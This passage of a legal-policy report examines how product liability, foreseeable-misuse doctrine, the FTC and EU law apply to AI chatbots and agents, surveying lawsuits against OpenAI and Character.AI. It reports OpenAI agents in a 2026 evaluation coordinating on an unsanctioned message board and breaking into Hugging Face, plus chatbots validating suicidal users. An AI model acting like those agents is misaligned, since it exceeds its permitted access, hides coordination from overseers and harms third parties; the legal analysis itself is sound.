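For AI agents, this reasoning would favour a provider whose user read a clear warning and then switched off every permission prompt. It would help the provider less if the user approved a harmful action by mistake after answering fifty prompts that day. Even the first case differs from Hood's, because Hood needed a screwdriver to remove the guards, whereas an agent's provider may supply the switch that turns prompts off. Wilkinson also relied partly on how rarely anyone removed the guards. A provider that knew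 from its records that a third of its users had switched off the prompts could hardly claim that its warnings were working.

### Criminal use

In February 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued companies whose fertiliser products the bombers had allegedly used. It argued that the companies knew of earlier bombings and could, at little cost, have made their products harder to misuse.

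Roth (1999) upheld the pretrial dismissal of *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp*. The fertiliser was safe as fertiliser and became dangerous only after criminals altered it and combined it with other things. New Jersey law makes a company responsible for misuse that is *objectively foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable maker would have anticipated it from the industry's general experience. Even given earlier attacks, this one was no more than "a remote or theoretical possibility", and a particular company's own knowledge did not change that. The bombers' crime also broke the chain of causation between the sale and the deaths.

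That is hard to accept as a prediction, because the complaint described earlier attacks in several countries and European laws meant to prevent more. Roth's other reason is stronger. A court deciding whether a company owes a duty considers fairness as well as foreseeability, and makers of ordinary materials would otherwise face almost endless liability. New York courts go further and may find no duty to prevent a crime even when it has happened before. A federal court in New York rejected a claim over poisoned Tylenol capsules even though someone had tampered with the product in the same way four years earlier.

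Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the result in the Port Authority case but warned that it rested on "a slender and temporal reed". He thought that experience and makers' failure to use available safeguards might eventually create new duties.

### Complete defence or reduced damages

Misuse may defeat a claim completely, or it may lead the court to divide responsibility and reduce what the maker pays. *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) lists unforeseeable misuse among the complete defences in US law. Some courts reach the same result by treating it as a sign that the product was never defective. The difference can matter because a company normally has to prove a defence, while the injured person has to prove the defect.

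| Place | Effect of the user's conduct |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | Misuse that the supplier could not reasonably foresee defeats the claim |
| New Jersey | Misuse or alteration need not defeat the claim if it was objectively foreseeable |
| New York | A substantial alteration that causes the injury can defeat the claim, even if the maker could foresee it |
| Maryland | Altering a product against clear warnings defeats a claim of defective design |
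| Louisiana in 1980 | Carelessness did not bar a claim, but knowingly and unreasonably accepting the danger did |
| Florida, in the Benavides case | The jury divided responsibility, and Tesla owed compensation only for its 33% share |

According to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1403 NMRA* (2025), a jury instruction with official notes, jurors should focus on whether the risk was foreseeable and not on how blameworthy the user was. If the use and the risk were foreseeable, the injured person does not have to prove that the supplier could have foreseen the particular harm.

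Most states have some form of *comparative fault*, under which jurors assign each party a percentage of the blame. If a careless user suffers $100,000 of harm and the jury finds the user 40% responsible, the maker pays $60,000. In many states the user gets nothing if their share passes a threshold, often half. Comparative fault suits reckless delegation better than an all-or-nothing rule, because the user who ignored the warning and the company that made it easy to ignore may both have contributed to the loss.

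### The Federal Trade Commission's unfairness test

Courts award damages after someone has been hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act earlier. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

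The second condition matters for misuse because a company can argue that customers would have avoided the harm by following the instructions. The FTC considered that argument in its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, about tractors that could spray hot fuel when a farmer opened the tank. Farmers generally knew that they should not refuel a hot engine, but the FTC reasoned that people can reasonably avoid an injury only if they also understand why the precaution is necessary. Hood lost his case over the saw despite making much the same argument as the FTC, so a warning that satisfies a state court might not satisfy the FTC.

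The Federal Trade Commission's position on misuse of AI has changed. In March 2023, a post on its business blog advised companies offering generative AI to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage, and even whether to release the product. The post argued that warning customers was not enough and that safeguards should be built in. In 2024, the commission took a similar view in a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. It alleged that the review generator helped people post fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering it.

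Two of the five commissioners dissented in the Rytr case, and in December 2025 the commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The 2023 post was nonbinding staff advice, and the reversal makes it a poor guide to what the agency will now enforce. But the statutory test is still law, and a future commission could apply it more strictly.

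### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Software counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet. The directive's preamble (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

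A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, courts must consider the "reasonably foreseeable use of the product". The European Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), had "use and misuse", but the final article omits "misuse". The preamble partly restores it by stating that foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Foreseeable use also includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

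That wording is close to ISO's definition of foreseeable misuse but narrower, because it covers only lawful behaviour that is not too unreasonable. A speeding driver like Leleux might fall outside it. Someone who approves an agent's request in a moment of inattention probably falls within it. Reckless delegation is harder to classify, since giving an agent full access to a computer is lawful and predictable but may still be unreasonable after a clear warning.

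The directive is stricter than comment j about warnings because, under its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person.

The maker's liability "may be reduced or disallowed" where the damage results from both a defect and "the fault of the injured person". The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. But another person's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. If a court had applied this rule to the Benavides crash and found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation rather than a third of it. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of that sum from others under national law.

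People who sue over AI also get help proving their claims. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

The directive has a large gap for workplace agents. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used it privately. An employer would therefore have no claim under it if its agent deleted a department's files. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, unless they could restore them for free. Other laws and contracts may cover the employer, but the EU has no special liability law for AI. Kierans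 and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate proposal in early 2025.

### Does product law suit AI models?

US courts have not settled whether software is a product, although some recent decisions have treated apps and chatbots as products. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that product liability fits AI models less well than many scholars suppose, even if the models qualify as products. He prefers to rely mainly on *negligence*, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

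The idea of design can be hard to apply to AI models. A company writes the standing instructions for its chatbot, so a jury can sensibly ask whether different instructions would have been safer. But much of a model's behaviour emerges from training on data, and nobody chose it the way an engineer chooses a blade guard. If a company released a model after too little testing, asking jurors to compare "an alternative design" may confuse them. The law professor Bryan Choi has also objected that courts might study the AI system as an object and neglect the work of the people who made it.

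Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of product liability for AI, replies that injured people can use those human choices as evidence, including how developers cleaned the training data and tested the model. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework can still distort how much those choices count. His objection is strongest for what happens after release. A provider may have a well-designed model but a monitoring team that carelessly ignores signs of dangerous use, and negligence law addresses that carelessness more directly than product liability does.

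Product liability also applies only to products that someone sells or distributes commercially. It would not cover harm from a model that a thief steals from a badly protected server, or from one that a company uses only internally. These gaps matter less when the customer of a commercial agent is careless, because the company has distributed the agent. In those cases, product law and negligence often raise similar questions, since the risk-utility test involves many of the factors a jury would consider in judging reasonable care.

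Negligence can be hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, who favours liability without fault for AI developers, points out that an injured person may have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can trace why a model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on causation when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Some presume, for example, that a person would have followed an adequate warning. How far judges will do the same for AI is uncertain.

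Either kind of liability can discourage companies from studying misuse. A provider that measures how often customers give agents too much access creates records that lawyers can use to show it knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ignorance is not reliable protection, though, because a court may ask what a reasonable maker would have foreseen. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts should check that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

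## How are courts applying these rules to AI companies?

The main US lawsuits against AI companies are still at an early stage, and none has produced a verdict on how far a company is liable for misuse it could have predicted. *Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question most directly, because OpenAI has blamed the user's death on his own misuse.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* that chat logs in the lawsuit showed that the model, GPT-4o, discouraged him from seeking help and assisted with his plans. Courthouse News quotes his parents' claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", because OpenAI had built it to encourage and validate whatever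 Adam expressed.

The parents also allege that OpenAI launched the model knowing that its emotionally engaging features would endanger minors without guardrails, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If the parents can prove that, they will have strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. Under the consumer-expectation test, they also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

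### OpenAI's misuse defence

OpenAI answered in November 2025. To the extent that anything "caused" the death, it argued, the cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to several of its terms of use:

| Term that OpenAI cited | Conduct the term anticipates |
|---|---|
| Users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian | Teenagers signing up without asking |
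| Users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm | People in crisis turning to the chatbot |
| Users may not bypass its safety measures | People talking their way past a refusal |
| Users accept the risk and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth | People relying on it too much |

These terms are poor evidence that Adam's conduct was unforeseeable, since OpenAI could hardly forbid conduct it hadn't considered. The ban alone might show only that the company's lawyers found the conduct conceivable, which is a lower standard than foreseeable. But OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Those referrals are among the company's best evidence that it took precautions, and they also suggest that it expected some users to be suicidal.

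The terms could still help OpenAI if a jury treats them as warnings or as a reason to assign part of the blame to the user. Defendants tend to list every defence they may need in their first answer, so OpenAI may later drop the word "unforeseeable" and keep "unauthorized". It could also argue more narrowly that it foresaw users in distress but not one who would carry on after so many referrals. That argument would resemble the case of Wilson Hood, who removed his saw's guards despite at least seven warnings. But Hood dismantled the safeguard himself, while the parents say ChatGPT kept helping their son.

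The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing", according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2025). He objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

OpenAI's other defences do not depend on whether it could foresee what Adam did. It denies that ChatGPT caused his death, citing his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also says he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It invokes Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, though it is disputed whether a chatbot's own replies count as such content.

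In February 2026, San Francisco's Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eugene Volokh's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists Raine among them. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused challenges to the legal adequacy of the complaints, so it did not test the misuse defence. The litigation was still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

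OpenAI also disputes that product liability applies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service" and not a product. A federal judge in Florida had already considered a similar argument from another company.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Character.AI is an app for talking with AI characters, many of them based on fictional people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

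In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) continue. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and one had refused to do so for a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. Conway dealt with this by separating what the characters said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also about the following design choices:

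- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems.
- Its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.

Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects like these, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

That distinction works well for age checks but less well for the characters' humanlike manner, which users encounter mostly as text. It would be harder still to apply in Raine, where the main alleged defect is a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user. OpenAI could argue that this tendency is expression, while the family could argue that it is a design choice OpenAI made through training.

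Conway also had to decide whether Character Technologies owed Sewell a duty of care. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of him, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent suicide. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and is in a position to control it. Garcia alleged that Google had earlier refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character Technologies' founders built there, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. Taking these allegations as true, Conway held that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk.

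Under that test, Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted her son's death in particular. However, the ruling offers little guidance on misuse. The app was rated as suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024, so a 14-year-old talking to its characters was using it much as the company intended.

The defendants also argued that Garcia had not claimed to read software warnings or use parental controls. Conway knew of no authority requiring her to. Garcia only had to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. If the case had gone to trial, evidence that she ignored warnings could still have defeated that part of the case.

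Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The court declined to certify an early appeal in July 2025, the National Law Review reports. According to the commentator scenarica in *The Warning Label*, the case later settled together with others across four states, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Garcia is therefore one trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts may follow or reject. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope".

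### People who relied on medical advice

Several newer suits involve people who trusted a chatbot too much, which is closer to ordinary careless use. In a suit filed in 2026, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

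According to scenarica, OpenAI responded to one lawsuit over medical advice by saying that ChatGPT was never designed to replace a healthcare provider and that it tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. This argument about intended use would be stronger if ChatGPT refused to give individual medical instructions, because a user who receives a detailed dosing schedule has some reason to think the product is meant to supply one. A court would also have to consider how much the user knew. Someone who hides a doctor's contrary advice from the chatbot has a weaker claim than someone who reports every symptom and follows the reply.

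### Violence by users

The suits over violence raise the question of whether a company must foresee what a user will do to someone else. In one, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence, which the widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

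OpenAI's point about the gunman's plans is a good answer to the claim that it should have warned someone about him. It is a weaker answer to a claim about design, because a company can predict that a few of its many users will ask for help with a shooting without knowing which user will attempt one. If the court reads Florida law as Conway did, that general risk could be enough to create a duty. But the court does not have to follow her, and OpenAI can also argue that the gunman's crime broke the chain of causation, as the World Trade Center bombers' crime did in the fertiliser case.

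The first seven suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 claim that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The plaintiffs also call ChatGPT defective because it neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help. British Columbia's government has sued too, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

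By September the number of claims had reached 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the allegations are true, OpenAI cannot easily reuse the argument it made in Florida, that it had no way of knowing. It could still argue that a flag is only a suspicion, and that a duty to report every flagged account would send police the conversations of many harmless people.

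Two other cases involve users with alleged delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs about her. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* describes a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI shut his account in August 2025 after an automated safety flag, restored it after human review, and received a formal abuse notice from her that November. Her claim depends less than the others on whether OpenAI could have predicted such harm in general, because she says she warned the company herself.

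Judges have issued orders in three of these disputes, but none of the orders decided what OpenAI should have foreseen:

- In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over the Connecticut deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he did not expect the state case to resolve every claim.
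- The same month, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing and to give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers. OpenAI had suspended the account a few days earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.
- In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, as reported in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

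The release may matter most for foreseeability, because the conversations could show how clear the warning signs were.

### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured customer to sue first. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes an 83-page complaint alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Its case treats violence and self-harm by users as product dangers that OpenAI should have addressed.

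On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include suicide, violence, reinforced delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states argue that OpenAI had reason to know of the dangers from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs, and that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

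A misuse defence is a poor response to this kind of claim. If OpenAI told parents that its product was safe for teenagers while it knew many would get past the safeguards, the promise could be misleading even if each of those teenagers broke the rules. The states must still prove what OpenAI promised and what it knew, and a general statement about caring for safety would be harder to call deceptive than a specific one about how well a safeguard works.

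The October suits also cite a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

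California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under this theory, OpenAI should have predicted the conduct of its own agents, not that of its customers.

That makes California's case unusual in two ways. No customer misused anything, so OpenAI cannot blame a user's breach of its terms. The agents were also being tested, not used by a customer, which puts the case near the gap in product liability for systems that a company uses internally. Ordinary negligence may fit better there. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", which would make it much harder to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable, though it does not prove that OpenAI could have foreseen this one.

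### What no court has decided

None of the rulings so far decides whether breaking a chatbot's terms of use makes a user's conduct unforeseeable or only gives a jury a reason to reduce damages. The court in Raine could rule on that, unless the parties settle first.

Courts have also not yet decided how specifically a company must foresee a harm. Early in a case about self-harm, Conway accepted that a general risk to users was enough to create a duty. No court has said whether the same reasoning applies when a user attacks someone else, or whether flagging an account internally creates a duty to act.

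California's suit may show when a developer should foresee that its agents will break into another company's computers, but it does not involve a customer who gave an agent too much authority. A court deciding such a case would have to rely largely on older decisions about saws, tyres and cars.

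## What is the intended use of a model that can do almost anything?

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. Its provider can write one down, but the same model will also draft a will, rank job applicants and explain a blood test. With a mitre saw or a glucose meter, the maker states a narrow purpose, engineers list the tasks it involves, and any other predictable use counts as misuse. Without a narrow purpose, it is hard to decide which tasks are critical, which users to test, or whether a strange request is misuse.

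Several laws also impose duties only on products with certain intended uses. A provider can therefore escape a duty to plan for misuse by the way it describes its product.

### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The AI Act takes much of its approach from product safety law. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents (European Commission, *Article 3*). Advertisements therefore help define the purpose, as the manual does.

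The same article defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. ISO's definition mentions only human behaviour. The Act's wording could therefore cover a case where a seller's agent talks a buyer's agent into a terrible deal, even though neither human did anything unexpected. For human conduct, the Act stays close to ISO, since Recital 65, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour".

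Foreseeable misuse matters mainly for *high-risk* systems. These include AI safety components in regulated products and systems intended for certain sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan among its examples. Providers of such systems have three duties that mention misuse:

| Article | What the provider must do | How misuse comes in |
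|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Evaluate the risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions for use | Describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Aim oversight at risks from misuse as well as from intended use |

Article 9 probably requires providers to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them, though its wording is puzzling. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, step (a) is to identify the risks of intended use, and step (b) is to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. But step (d) calls for measures against the risks from step (a), so read literally, a provider would have to evaluate the risks of misuse but not reduce them. However, a later paragraph calls for reducing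 the risks identified and evaluated under all these steps, and it puts design ahead of information, much as ISO 14971 does. Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The complacency experiments with flight simulators give little reason to think awareness alone will keep people checking that output.

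### Who owes these duties, and when

The provider of the high-risk system has most of these duties. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model counts as the tool's provider, even if it knows little about how the model works. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through such a case with staff from a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They concluded that the company building the tool may struggle to get the technical information from the model's provider that it needs to show compliance.

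Deployers have lighter duties, and private individuals have none of them, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. When someone uses an agent on their own email at home, any precaution the law requires has to come from a company further up the supply chain.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

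### When foreseeable use becomes intended use

Suppose a provider sells a general office assistant and says nothing about hiring, and a manager uses it to rank job applicants. Article 9 applies only if the assistant is already high-risk, and whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. If hiring is not part of that purpose, the provider has no duty under Article 9 to plan for the manager's conduct, however predictable it was. The employer may instead take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

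The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would partly close this gap. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it "may set a high bar". Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

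Under this approach, some uses that would have been foreseeable misuse become intended uses, and the provider takes on the full set of duties. The office assistant would be high-risk unless its provider ruled out hiring in every relevant document. This is better than accepting a single line in the terms, but the provider could still meet the test by editing its documents without changing the product, and the manager could keep using it to rank applicants.

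The amended Act gives providers another reason to write exclusions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that when a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give the customer documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system that way.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even a strict version would do little to help the department whose office agent deleted its files, because ordinary file management is not on the list of high-risk uses. The agent's provider would normally have no duty under Article 9 to consider careless users.

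### Rules for the most capable models

EU law instead regulates the general-purpose models underneath these products by what they can do, with extra duties for models that pose *systemic risk*. This is risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on those models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce these risks, and protect the models against theft. Purpose still matters to some extent, since providers of general-purpose models must also generally document the tasks they intend a model to perform and their policy on acceptable use.

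The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet the extra duties. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also look for other systemic risks. Several of the Code's requirements concern how people will use the model:

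- Tests should show what the model can do when someone connects it to tools or builds it into a larger system, and not just how it answers single questions.
- Providers should work through scenarios of harm, including how malicious users might exploit the model.
- They should keep gathering evidence after release, including incident reports and feedback from users.
- They should decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. If it is not, they should restrict the model or hold it back.

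This comes closer to a release decision based on actual use than anything in the high-risk rules. But the threshold is high, and one employee who carelessly approves a command does not create a systemic risk. There might be one if a hundred thousand employees gave the same faulty agent full access to their companies' networks, and a provider following the Code would have good reason to include that scenario.

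Sources disagree about what a company gains by following the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* says that following it creates a presumption that the company complies with the Act. The European Parliament's briefing says the presumption comes only from following harmonised standards, which the Commission has not yet requested for these models. The briefing's account fits the Act better, because the Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but grants the presumption only to those that follow harmonised standards.

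Unlike the high-risk duties, the model rules are already enforceable by the Commission, as of 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their safety practices in response.

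### Where the rules fit agents poorly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote the AI Act for systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles, and that agents have none of these. Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees persuaded it to give steep discounts, and it sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

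One of their criticisms concerns Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy makes sense for a system that labels images, but less so for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single answer is correct.

They criticize Article 9 for not adequately covering harms that emerge in real use and that the provider did not foresee. This is only partly fair, because Article 9 also has providers evaluate risks that show up in monitoring after release, so they should assess an unforeseen harm once it has happened. They also write that researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used on the vending machine. Perhaps nobody could have listed the exact methods, but anyone who has run a snack shop in an office could have predicted that staff would ask for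 discounts, and Anthropic had seen them do it by the second trial.

The strongest part of the paper concerns deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment. These choices largely determine how much damage a mistake can do. Yet the paper finds that the Act's only performance-related duties for deployers are to monitor the system and keep logs. The model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when someone combines the model with particular tools. In cases of reckless delegation, the company with the most control over an agent's permissions therefore has some of the lightest duties. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

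The paper's discussion of misuse covers malicious actors, who use agents for attacks or hijack other people's agents. It says that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and less well when harm builds up over a long series of actions. The same is true of careless use, where each of fifty approvals may look reasonable but together they may cause trouble.

### The American draft guidance

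The United States has no equivalent of Article 9. The nearest federal document is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1 after the standards agency that housed the institute. It gives developers of powerful models voluntary advice under seven objectives. These include identifying possible misuse, planning for it, monitoring it after release, and disclosing how the developer manages it.

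The institute defines "misuse" as deliberate harm to public safety, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of real people without consent. A footnote excludes accidental harms, so the definition doesn't cover an accountant who sends unchecked figures or an employee who gives an agent too much access. A developer could follow all seven objectives without considering ordinary users who make mistakes in a hurry.

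The institute's document acknowledges that misuse is difficult to anticipate when a model can work in fields its developer never considered. It recommends starting from potential harms and estimating how much the model would add to a malicious actor's existing means. This works fairly well for bioweapons, where the list of catastrophes is short, but there is no such list for careless use.

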